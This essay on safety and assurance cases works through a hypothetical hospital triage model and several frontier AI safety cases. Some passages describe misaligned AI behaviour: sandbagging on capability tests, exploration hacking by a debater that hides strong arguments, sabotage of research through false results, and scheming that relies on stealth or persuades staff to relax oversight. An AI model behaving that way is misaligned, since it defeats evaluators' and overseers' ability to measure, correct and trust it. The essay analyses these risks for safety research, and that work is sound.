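Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use CAE substitution in *Safety case template for frontier AI* to argue that a model is too weak to give cyberattackers dangerous help. They call the template a proof of concept, and it treats every claim as simply true or false. The substitutions are in the template's branch on known types of attack, whereas the confidence study with the seven-day limit used the branch on new types.

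That branch starts from risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the worry is that an AI system could help someone without technical skills to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. Developers cannot try this out on real infrastructure, so they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The argument then has two steps:

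1. The system scored below the apprentice's level, so it cannot do the tasks at that level.
2. The system cannot do the tasks at that level, so it cannot raise an unskilled attacker to that level in a real attack.

The side-claim for step 2 is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. "Represent" is too vague here. Step 2 requires the more specific claim that if the system could give this help in a real attack, it would also score above the threshold. The tasks can therefore be easier than real attacks but not harder in any way that matters, because a system might fail a set of extremely hard puzzles and still be very useful to someone attacking ordinary networks. By contrast, the conclusion about the triage model is that it does well, so its test patients must be at least as hard to rate as the hospital's own.

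Developers also have to set the threshold, ideally by measuring how apprentices and unskilled people score without the AI system. Goemans and colleagues warn that study participants may be less motivated than real attackers. If the apprentices don't try hard, the threshold will be too low, which errs on the side of caution. Low effort from the unskilled people who work with the AI system is dangerous, because it makes the system look less helpful than it is.

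Step 1 depends on a side-claim that the testers drew out the system's full ability. They may not have tried enough prompts, tools or further training, or the system may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Training the system on examples of solved tasks provides evidence against both, but a hostile state might have better examples than the testers. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting cautious thresholds to allow for this.

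The argument leaves three side-claims without evidence. The first, that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The second is that tasks are adequate if their selection and thresholds are adequate. The third is that poor testing and sandbagging are the only key reasons for a misleadingly low score. The second and third are open assumptions because no definition can settle them.

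### The rule for replacing a module

Let the old module be (A, G), with assumptions A and guarantee G, and let the new one be (A′, G′). The new module can take the old one's place, with no change elsewhere, if it meets three conditions:

- It assumes no more: whenever everything in A is true, everything in A′ is true.
- It guarantees no less: whenever G′ is true, G is true.
- Its terms have the same sense as the old module's.

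To see why, suppose all the case's remaining assumptions are true and its evidence is right. Then everything in A is true, because the old case either supported each item or listed it among the remaining assumptions. So everything in A′ is true, and the new module's argument establishes G′, which implies G. The rest of the case used only G from the old module, so the top claim still follows.

Suppose the new triage model rates at most 0.8% of urgent patients low and needs the same data as before. It meets the second condition because 0.8% is within the 1% limit. If it also needed a list of each patient's medicines, the hospital would have to discharge that extra assumption or add it to the conditions on its top claim. The third condition would fail if the developer now counted as urgent only patients who need care within ten minutes, while the hospital counted everyone who needs care within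 an hour.

A replacement that breaks the rule may still be acceptable. If nurses miss 7% of the urgent patients rated low, a model with a limit of 1.1% would give a total of 0.077%, which is within the hospital's limit of 0.1%. But someone would have to redo the calculation to show this, and the rule is meant to identify replacements that can be made without that step.

### An upgrade that makes the hospital less safe

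Suppose the hospital has run its second trial and found that nurses who see the rating miss 7% of the urgent patients whom the model rated low. Its case then supports a total of 1% × 7% = 0.07%. The new model arrives with its limit of 0.8%, the same data requirements and the same definitions, so it seems to meet all three conditions. However, its misses are harder to spot, and the nurses miss 15% of them:

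0.8% × 15% = 0.12%

The hospital now misses 12 in 10,000 urgent patients, against a limit of 10. The top claim has become false even though the module's own guarantee improved.

This can happen if some patients show visible signs of illness, such as laboured breathing, and others don't. Suppose nurses miss 5% of the low-rated urgent patients with visible signs and 45% of those without, whichever model the hospital uses.

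| Per 10,000 urgent patients | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low, with visible signs | 95 | 60 |
| Rated low, without visible signs | 5 | 20 |
| Nurse also misses, with visible signs | 4.75 | 3 |
| Nurse also misses, without visible signs | 2.25 | 9 |
| Total missed by the hospital | 7 | 12 |

The new model makes fewer of the errors that nurses usually catch and four times as many of those that they often don't.

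The replacement rule is still correct, but the upgrade changed the meaning of another premise in the calculation, that nurses miss at most 10% of the urgent patients whom "the model" rated low. "The model" referred to the old model during the trial and now refers to the new one. The trial gave the premise defeasible support, and the upgrade is an undercutting defeater because it gives a reason to doubt that the trial still applies. This doubt affects a part of the case that nobody edited. If the premise had specified the model's version, a reviewer would have seen that the hospital had no evidence about the new one.

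The interface omits the share of urgent patients whom the model rates low and who show no visible signs. Suppose the old module had guaranteed that this share was at most 0.05%, and the claim about the nurses had relied on that guarantee. The new model's share is 0.2%, so the new module would have offered a weaker guarantee, and the rule would have blocked the replacement.

The hospital may not know what makes a miss hard to spot. It could instead make the nurse claim depend on the exact version of the model used in the trial. It would then have to re-examine the claim after every update, which is a lot of work, but nobody would have to guess in advance which feature matters.

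The hospital could also run both models on the same records, without involving nurses, and look for urgent patients whom only the new model rates low. If there are no such patients, and the nurses examine low-rated patients exactly as before, the total cannot rise, because the nurses face the same errors or fewer. In the table, at least 15 of the new model's 20 misses without visible signs must be such patients. The check would not show whether nurses trust the new model more because they have heard that it is better.

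A new module can also weaken a case if its guarantee is stronger but less well supported. For example, if the developer tested the new model on far fewer patients and the hospital's doubt about its limit rose from 0.03 to 0.08, the sum of doubts would double from 0.05 to 0.10. The new module might also rely on a report that another module already uses.

### Equivalent today, different tomorrow

In classical logic, equivalent sets of premises can replace each other in any argument. Buraglio, Dvořák and Woltran (2026), in *On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation*, explain that this usually fails when reasoning is not monotonic. One of their examples compares two programs with a single rule each. With hospital claims in place of their letters, the rules are:

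- The trial applies, unless we can show that the model has changed.
- The trial applies.

As long as nobody has reported a change to the model, both programs conclude that the trial applies. If we add the fact that the model has changed, only the second program still does.

Two programs P and Q are strongly equivalent if P ∪ R and Q ∪ R give the same answers for every set of rules R. A hospital that checks only whether a new module supports the same conclusions today as the old one has tested ordinary equivalence, which is not enough if the case must still hold after later updates.

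The notation also matters, because a doubt that would reopen a claim in one tool might have no effect in another. In another example from Buraglio and colleagues, a detective believes that two murder suspects have an alibi, then learns that the witness was drunk. In a graph of arguments, the new information can attack the alibi, and the two suspects come back under suspicion. In the logic program, the alibi is a fact, and adding a rule cannot remove a fact, so the suspects stay cleared.

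### Attack graphs with the same input and output

Strong equivalence is a very strict test for modules, because the added information can attack any argument inside them. In *On the Input/Output behavior of argumentation frameworks*, Baroni, Boella and colleagues (2014) instead treat a module as a black box that affects the outside only through attacks across its boundary. Their graphs consist of arguments and attacks between them, much like claims and defeaters. An argument is accepted if it has no attackers or all of them are rejected, rejected if at least one attacker is accepted, and undecided otherwise.

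Two modules are input-output equivalent if they have the same effect on the outside arguments for every possible labelling of those arguments, even if the modules are completely different inside.

In the simplest example, each argument in a chain attacks the next. An accepted outside argument attacks the first argument, and the last one attacks a claim.

| Arguments in the chain | Their labels, in order | The claim |
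|---|---|---|
| Four | Rejected, accepted, rejected, accepted | Rejected |
| Two | Rejected, accepted | Rejected |
| One | Rejected | Accepted |

A chain of two arguments can replace a chain of four, but a single argument can't, because what matters is whether the number of arguments is even or odd. An editor could therefore shorten a long exchange of doubts and replies by two steps at a time, provided that nothing else attacks the part removed. Baroni and colleagues use such replacements to compare two published reconstructions of a court case about who owned a valuable baseball. The reconstructions differ in many details but reduce to a comparable basic structure.

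Sometimes two modules behave differently only for inputs that cannot occur where they are used. Baroni and colleagues call replacing one such module with the other "contextually legitimate". Similarly, two triage models that differ only in how they rate children might be interchangeable in a hospital that treats only adults, but they would no longer be if the hospital opened a children's ward.

Replacing a module with an equivalent one leaves every outside label unchanged under some semantics but not others. A semantics is the rule for choosing among labellings when a graph allows several. Baroni and colleagues prove that the outside labels stay the same under four of the seven semantics they study, including the "grounded" one, which decides as little as possible. The labels can change under the "preferred" semantics, which decides as much as possible.

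The counterexample contains a loop: an outside argument E₁ attacks the module, the module attacks E₂, and E₂ attacks E₁. Before the replacement there are two preferred labellings, one that accepts E₂ and one that leaves it undecided. Replacing the module with an equivalent one leaves only the labelling that accepts E₂. A reviewer who accepts a claim only if every preferred labelling accepts it would therefore start accepting E₂, although nobody had edited that part of the graph. Without the attack from E₂ to E₁, the replacement would be harmless. If the whole graph has no loops, as in a tree of doubts and replies, only one labelling satisfies the three rules, so the problem cannot arise.

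These theorems leave out most of what reviewers of an assurance case worry about. The labels have no percentages, all attacks are equally strong, and the graph has no links for support. The graph also doesn't show what an argument means or whether two arguments rely on the same evidence. The modules for both triage models would contribute the same accepted claim, that the model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low, so they would look equivalent.

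Someone would have to show the difference by adding to the new module an argument that the model has changed, and drawing an attack from it to the argument that the nurse trial applies. The new module would then affect the arguments outside it differently, and the theorem would no longer permit the exchange. But only someone who had already thought of the problem would draw that attack.

### The reusable AI templates of 2026

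Lee and colleagues propose a library of modules so that developers don't have to write each safety case from scratch. Developers could reuse a module across systems and contexts by changing only the specific claim and the evidence. A full case would combine several patterns, each contributing a module that its team can update independently.

The top claim in their pattern for updates is that a system remains acceptably safe after a given change. The support for this claim includes a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version on safety benchmarks, live indicators that stay within agreed limits, and a record of who approved the new version. The claims also state the version and scope they apply to, which helps reviewers check that the new module assumes no more than the old one and uses its terms in the same sense. But the pattern doesn't include a check of which other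 modules have evidence that involved the old version. The hospital could follow the pattern, find that the new model did better on every benchmark, and still miss 12 in 10,000 urgent patients.

The benchmark comparison is also too lenient, because it requires only that the new model show no statistically significant degradation. Suppose the old model missed 10 of 1,000 urgent patients, and the new one missed 16 of 1,000 others. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the new model would pass, although it may well be worse. The library's pattern for systems without a settled right answer has a better test, which requires developers to show with a stated level of confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. This test is harder to pass when the trial is small, whereas the benchmark comparison becomes easier.

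One of Lee and colleagues' examples of reasoning by analogy is more worrying. They imagine a diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. The argument is that the new tool is safe because only the interface has changed. But the interface may determine whether a nurse sees the rating before examining the patient, which is the difference between the hospital's first trial and daily practice. Lee and colleagues say that such analogies need careful justification, but in this one they treat the interface as if it could not matter.

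Their case study comes closer to what the hospital needs, because it measures a person and an AI system together. A government process used two human reviewers to assess tenders, and a pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. The difference is less than half a tender, so it is not evidence that the mixed pairs were better.

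Consistency is also a poor measure of safety here. If the human reviewer saw the AI system's scores and deferred to them, inconsistency would fall even if the scores were wrong. If the reviewer did not see them, the trial has the same weakness as the hospital's first one, because the remaining reviewer does see the system's assessments in actual use.

The study breaks the condition about terms because it uses one symbol for both the difference between the pairs (−0.2 percentage points) and the mixed pairs' own rate (2.8%), then compares that symbol with a limit of 5%. The limit allows the new process to be inconsistent in up to 5% of cases if it applies to the rate, but up to 8% if it applies to the difference.

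### A checklist for a model update

The hospital could put the following questions to any new version of the model. The answers are for the 0.8% model.

| Question | Answer for the new triage model |
|---|---|
| Does the new module need anything that the old one didn't? | No |
| Do its terms, test population and units have the same meaning as before? | Yes |
| Is every guarantee at least as strong, within a margin fixed in advance? | The 0.8% is; the share rated low without visible signs is four times as high |
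| Is each guarantee at least as well supported, by evidence that no other module shares? | Check the size and source of the new test |
| Which evidence elsewhere in the case involved the old model? | The second nurse trial |
| Which urgent patients does the new model rate low that the old one didn't? | At least 15 in 10,000, all without visible signs |
| Have people used the new model under normal conditions, and what did they miss? | Yes; nurses missed 15% of the urgent patients rated low |
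| Does the top claim still follow from the new figures? | No: 0.12% exceeds 0.1% |

If the hospital cannot yet answer one of these questions, it has a new open assumption. It can keep the old version until it has the answer, or it can add the assumption to the conditions on its top claim and decide whether that conditional claim is enough to justify using the model.

Some evidence is still useful after an update to the AI system. In the cyber template, this includes the scores of apprentices working without the system, because those scores describe people and tasks. The system's own scores, and the evidence that testers drew out its full ability, apply only to the version tested. The hospital can likewise keep its staffing audit but has to repeat the nurse trial.

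The hospital should compare the two models on stored records first, because that might take an afternoon, while a new nurse trial could take months. If the comparison finds many new misses, the hospital can reject the update without a trial. If it finds none, a trial can focus on the remaining worry, that nurses will behave differently with the new model. This works only if the hospital can stay on the old version in the meantime, so it should settle that with the developer before it buys the system.

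## Frontier AI safety cases with assumptions left open

The hospital has one important open assumption and knows which study could settle it. Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, usually have several open assumptions, and for some of these nobody can yet describe a study that would help. How useful such a case is depends heavily on the decision it is meant to support.

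### A sketch based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours before returning something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results, and readers might be unable to tell.

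Debate is a training method for this situation. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and training rewards the one that a judge declares the winner. The debaters narrow their dispute to a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to solve the original problem. In the version that Buhl and colleagues consider, one debater breaks its conclusion into sub-claims and the other gives each one a probability.

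The sketch, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of the agent's answers are wrong.
3. While the company uses the agent, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε, because the developers hold debates about its work and keep training it on the results.
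4. An agent with an error rate of at most ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Each claim could be the guarantee of a separate module. The first two limit the error rate at the end of training, the third extends that limit to deployment, and the fourth connects the limit to safety. If all four are true, the conclusion follows for the agent. A second copy of the system, which advises developers directly but cannot run code, needs its own argument. The sketch also includes a side-claim that using the two copies together adds no risk.

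The support for the four claims is very uneven.

| Claim | What theory offers | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training succeeded | Fast algorithms find equilibria in a simpler kind of game | Ordinary training finds one in this game, and the agent has not avoided good strategies |
| Success implies correct answers | Perfect debaters with unlimited computing power could settle a vast class of problems | Real debaters can do the same, and judges make no systematic errors |
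| Correctness lasts | Frequent retraining limits the total loss if single mistakes are cheap | The developers retrain often enough and set it up properly |
| The setting tolerates errors | Arithmetic links the error rate to the number of bad actions | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs cannot coordinate |

The largest gap concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. A debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, and they leave the box for evidence empty. Their safety case also needs a guarantee that the agent isn't giving up much reward this way. They list several ideas for getting one, such as training one debater further while its opponent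 stays fixed and seeing whether the opponent's reward falls. But they concede that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, which makes this claim different from the nurse claim.

Buhl and colleagues argue for the second claim in two steps, because people cannot check the agent's answers directly. They imagine a computation, M, that would work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each endpoint. M would require far too much computing power to run. They argue first that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then that M's answers are mostly true.

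Mathematics can help with the first part, where the main danger is an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic that their new form of debate avoids this problem, and they want the finished case to include a proof that it does. But even a perfect proof would leave the second part open. A debater might commit the same fallacy as in Graydon's Desert Bank by defining one term differently in different sub-claims, and a judge who saw only one sub-claim at a time would miss it. Judges may also share a bias, which more training would not average out as it does random errors. In experiments so far, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that success has not carried over to settings where judges and debaters know about the same amount.

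The evidence box for the stability assumption is also empty. Stability means that small changes in the debaters' probabilities don't change the final answer. This assumption matters less for safety because the method returns no answer when a question is unstable, which makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. A regulator could therefore leave the assumption open, but the company paying for the agent would need evidence for it.

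### What an average error rate allows

The fourth claim also has a gap, although it looks like simple arithmetic. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions in a run and comparing it with Z, the number needed for sabotage. In an invented example, a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 20, so the agent makes one error per run on average.

If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run would be below one in a billion billion. But an agent that made no errors in 19 runs and 20 in the next would also average one per run. With n actions per run, the average alone gives only

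P(at least Z errors in a run) ≤ n × ε ÷ Z = 1,000 × 0.001 ÷ 20 = 5%

The sketch cautiously assumes that every error does as much harm as a skilled adversary could cause. Such an adversary would also choose when to make errors, so the argument needs an additional claim that errors don't cluster. Retraining can break up clusters only if the debates catch the errors.

Errors that the debates miss also add up over time. In a version of the argument that measures harm by degrees, Buhl and colleagues limit the total loss to something proportional to

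ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision:

ρ × k ÷ √T + ρ × ε′

The first part shrinks the longer the company uses the agent, because retraining corrects for changed conditions. Retraining does not change the second part, which can be small only if the debate game rewards correct answers or if no single decision can do much damage.

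For this reason the sketch does not extend to high-stakes settings, where one mistake could be catastrophic and the third and fourth claims both fail. Even for the offline data centre, Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques." They use it to decide what to study next, including better forms of debate, larger experiments and ways to detect exploration hacking. The empty boxes are the most valuable part for that purpose, since each marks a research problem.

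### An inability argument under review

Google DeepMind's case of 2025 avoids the question of whether training made a model honest. It argues that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not do serious damage even if it wanted to. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the argument as follows:

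- A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of these.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing, and being able to use, facts about AI systems and their oversight. The argument is valid, so any problem must be in the premises or their support.

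Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on the draft, but the two sides had little other contact. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then worked together to check its scope and logic, draw a model of the deployed system, trace possible routes to severe harm, weigh the evidence and write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case doesn't justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the bias of people who write a case for their own product.

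The reviewers object that the second premise is disjunctive, because it is true if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. They want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. Guidance on CAE discourages disjunctive arguments because authors often need both sub-claims for adequate confidence. The reviewers add that either ability alone might be enough for harm. A model without situational awareness could find everything it needs in its instructions, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight.

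These two examples are objections to the first premise. If a model needs both abilities to do harm, showing that it lacks one is enough. If either ability alone is enough to do harm, DeepMind has to rule out both. If some severe harms require neither, ruling out both doesn't support the top claim. Changing "or" to "and" would therefore strengthen the case but not repair it.

The reviewers give examples of harm that happened without either ability and without anyone at the companies having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

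Only the first example meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers had to write this definition themselves because DeepMind gave no threshold. Both examples were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about scheming than about the wider claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". But part of DeepMind's argument is the assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike is a counterexample. In its general form this assumption is false rather than open, so more evidence won't help, and DeepMind would have to replace it with a narrower one.

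### Missing side-claims and unanswered doubts

The reviewers found that the case lacks the side-claims needed to justify its steps, such as claims that the sub-claims cover everything, that they don't interact, and that any theory behind a step applies. They divide the system into eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers, and say that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one, the language model. The case therefore needs a side-claim that the other ten do not give the system an ability that the language model lacks. Memory is an obvious worry, because a model that learns little about its situation in one session could accumulate much more over many.

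The case also attaches evidence directly to claims, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. The situational awareness tests show why that argument is necessary. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can finish a task only by changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. It might also fail on purpose, and the tests are meant to rule out a model aware enough to do that. This doubt also applies to the stealth tests, so the two sub-claims are not independent ways of reaching the conclusion.

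The reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does badly at the skills they measure, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in use. They reported this in words because they found numerical estimates too subjective.

DeepMind had already listed many of the doubts, including that an AI system may act faster than its overseers, that staff may supervise AI less closely than they supervise people, and that it had compared the model with very few humans. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. The case is therefore unfinished by the standard of Assurance 2.0.

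The model's documentation cites DeepMind's safety case, but the reviewers could not tell whether anyone relied on it to approve a deployment or whether DeepMind meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind wrote it as research, most of the gaps are work still to do, and DeepMind deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to find them. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field.

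Most of the reviewers' recommendations would improve the case's interface. They say a developer should state which decision the case supports, which version of the system it covers, where and by whom the system will be used, which parts of the argument are weakest, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. "Internal deployment", for example, could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also ask for a log of hazards, numerical risk targets and a list of changes that would invalidate the case. DeepMind had limited the case to "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but gave no measurable test for when it would stop applying. If material has to stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists and what role it plays, and let trusted reviewers see it if possible.

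### RobotCorp tries to reuse the case

A customer who builds a product on a frontier model would like to reuse the developer's safety case as a module. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield had both worked on the earlier review, so their trial applies the review's objections in a new setting but does not independently check them.

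Four people spent twelve weeks playing the safety engineers and decision-makers of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. In the scenario, the chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The first plan was to approve the agent for general use, with DeepMind's safety case as support.

DeepMind's case fails both main conditions of the replacement rule. It assumes the oversight that Google has in place, but RobotCorp gets the model without that oversight. Its guarantee is also too weak, because RobotCorp counts a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty as unacceptable. A guarantee against losses above $1 billion would still allow a loss 99 times RobotCorp's limit. The unresolved defeaters are a third obstacle. Barrett and colleagues add that DeepMind presented its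 argument as an inability argument, but because it depends on oversight, it is really a control argument, one that relies on safeguards to contain the model.

RobotCorp's draft still keeps the inability argument as one of three lines of support for its claim about code. The other two are checks on the agent's code before it enters the product and physical limits that constrain the robots whatever the code does. The team expects to delete the inability argument from the next version. The list of doubts was more reusable than the guarantee because the team could use it to decide which safeguards to design.

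The new top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team divided this limit among sources of harm.

| Source of harm | Allowed chance | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to another safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly written |

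The three limits add up to 1 in 10,000, as they should, but three quarters of that allowance belongs to two cases that were outside the project. Until someone writes those cases, their limits remain open assumptions of the top claim, however well the team deals with scheming.

The third row has another problem. The team splits scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm the agent does directly to the company's own systems, but it assigns the row's whole 1 in 40,000 to the code and gives no figure for the direct harm. If the direct harm were also allowed 1 in 40,000, the overall limit would be 1 in 8,000. The team says elsewhere in the draft that it has not yet divided this part of the allowance, so the mistake would be easy to fix, but a reader who looked only at the first split would think the figures added up.

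Adding up the rows also requires every accident to belong to exactly one row. The team assigns an accident with several causes to the dominant one, but it has not tested this rule on such accidents. When it compared the draft with British government guidance on insider threats, it found that the draft omitted several of these mixed cases, including an AI system that influences an employee and one that helps a malicious outsider get into the company's systems.

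### A case for funding more work

The team listed 18 defeaters. It had dealt with one, by withdrawing the assumption that oversight of AI works as well as oversight of people, and the other 17 were unresolved. Eleven of the 18 concern the inability argument and would disappear if that argument were dropped, but several serious ones would remain. The agent might act faster than the company can respond, and the checks on its code might all fail for the same reason. Nobody had derived the target of 1 in 10,000 from anything. Employees who work with the agent for a long time may also change their habits in unforeseeable ways, a doubt that the team thought further evidence could not settle.

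The new safeguards existed only on paper, so there was no evidence for them. The draft marks nearly every item of evidence for them "to be gathered". The case could not support deployment in this state, so the team changed the decision from whether to deploy to whether RobotCorp should pay for developing the safeguards and collecting the evidence.

An unfinished case can support that decision because it lets the company check whether the top claim would follow if the assumptions proved true, the side-claims held, the doubts were settled and the evidence came out well. The company should check this before spending money. The team checked an earlier version of its draft and found that the claim would follow. If it had not, RobotCorp could have paid for excellent evidence and still been unable to use the agent.

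A conditional claim like this is not enough for a funding decision. The company also needs to know what the work would cost, how much the agent would save, and how likely the evidence is to be favourable. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the costs and benefits, so the trial shows only that the project isn't pointless, not that it is worth the money.

The trial also led Barrett and colleagues to ask AI developers for modules that customers can use. In other industries, suppliers of safety-critical parts state the conditions under which their guarantees hold and what the buyer must do to meet them. Railway engineers call these safety application conditions. Barrett and colleagues want developers of frontier models to state these conditions too, and to provide known ways the model can fail and test results for an exact configuration. They doubt that developers of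 the most capable models can still offer inability arguments, given the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A module showing that a model is safe in any setting because it is aligned would serve customers just as well, but Barrett and colleagues know of none.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues also question the usual justification for using safety cases in frontier AI, which is that they have worked in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that this justification holds only if AI developers also adopt the techniques those industries use.

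Some of their complaints are about form. For instance, in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the system poses no risk of new types of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault. A more serious complaint is about order. Safety engineers identify hazards first and then argue that they have dealt with each one, so the RobotCorp team was surprised that DeepMind's case claims that severe harm requires two abilities without first listing the ways severe harm could come about.

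Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal from researchers at the AI Security Institute to write separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pre-training (the first and longest stage of a model's training). The stages affect one another, and Feakins and colleagues fear that splitting them up would prevent anyone from evaluating the whole. Stated assumptions can deal with part of this problem. For example, a team that tests a model for deception could assume that training did not reward deception and leave the training team to discharge that assumption. The danger is real when each stage has a case and nobody writes the argument that joins the cases.

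The debate sketch addresses part of Feakins and colleagues' main criticism, since it relies on how developers train the agent and keep training it in use. But it still starts with a pre-trained model and contains little about the company. Feakins and colleagues think the organisation matters more as systems become more capable. The DeepMind reviewers agree, and one of their counter-cases is that product tests cannot justify deployment without evidence about change control, the integrity of the tests, governance and safety culture.

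Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that he is describing "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision already made, and that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The RobotCorp trial gives this reply some support, because writing the case changed both the design and the decision. But the participants were judging their own method, and the company was invented, so they didn't face the pressure to meet deadlines and sell a product that turns safety cases into paperwork.

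### Acting on an unfinished case

A decision-maker with an unfinished case has more choices than yes and no.

| Option | Example | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | Add "by scheming" to DeepMind's top claim | Make the system any safer |
| Limit deployment | Let only RobotCorp's product developers use the agent | Help if nobody enforces the limit |
| Set a date or trigger for review | Claim safety for three months, and check again after every model update | Support an assumption that never had support |
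| Fund the missing evidence | Pay for RobotCorp's safeguards and tests | Justify using the system in the meantime |
| Refuse | Send back a case that does not define its system | Show that the system is unsafe |

Narrowing a claim takes little work, and it is the right remedy when the old wording went beyond the argument. It becomes misleading when the narrower claim no longer fits the decision it is meant to support. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking whether a case is coherent only because its authors have defined the system too narrowly. DeepMind could limit its claim to scheming, but someone at Google would still have to consider accidents before employees used the model.

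Limiting deployment changes the system, so it can remove an assumption or make a mistake less harmful. The offline data centre in the debate sketch does both. But limits also introduce new assumptions. When RobotCorp's team kept the agent away from the company's safety and security staff, it had to add the doubt that someone might use the agent there anyway without the company noticing.

A date or trigger works best for an assumption that has good support now but may lose it later. The DeepMind reviewers suggest triggers such as a model update, a jump in capabilities, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. If an assumption has no support, waiting for a trigger amounts to testing it on the public. That may be acceptable for small harms that people would notice quickly and could reverse, but not for the catastrophes that most concern frontier safety cases.

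Paying for evidence makes sense if someone can say which study would settle the question and what result would be good enough. The nurse trial meets both conditions, but a guarantee against exploration hacking doesn't yet. Money for that guarantee would therefore be a research grant, and no company should plan a release date around the result.

Refusing a case can save a lot of time. The DeepMind reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, and say that with close contact with the developer they could have rejected it early on and asked for the missing descriptions first. Refusal is also the safest answer when the case depends on a false claim, or on one that nobody knows how to establish and that could lead to irreversible harm if wrong. But refusal leaves the hospital with its present way of sorting patients, which also misses some of them.

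To help with the choice, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker record, for each part of a case, whether they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. The second question applies equally well to open assumptions. Stability in the debate sketch can stay open if the decision is only about safety, but the claim about exploration hacking can't.

The hospital could combine several of these options. For a limited period, a second nurse could examine every patient with a low rating without knowing the rating or the first nurse's verdict. To hide the rating, the hospital would have to mix these patients with others, as in its earlier idea for a new workflow. If either nurse could correct a rating, the hospital would miss an urgent patient only when both nurses did. The second nurse would work under the conditions of the first trial, where nurses missed 5%, so the overall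 miss rate would be at most 1% × 5% = 0.05%, however much the first nurse deferred to the screen.

The pilot would meet the 0.1% limit without the open assumption, and the first nurse's results would slowly provide evidence about that assumption. If 1,000 urgent patients arrived each month, the model would rate about 10 of them low, far too few to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. The hospital would have to keep paying for the second nurse for many months, or run the separate trial as well.
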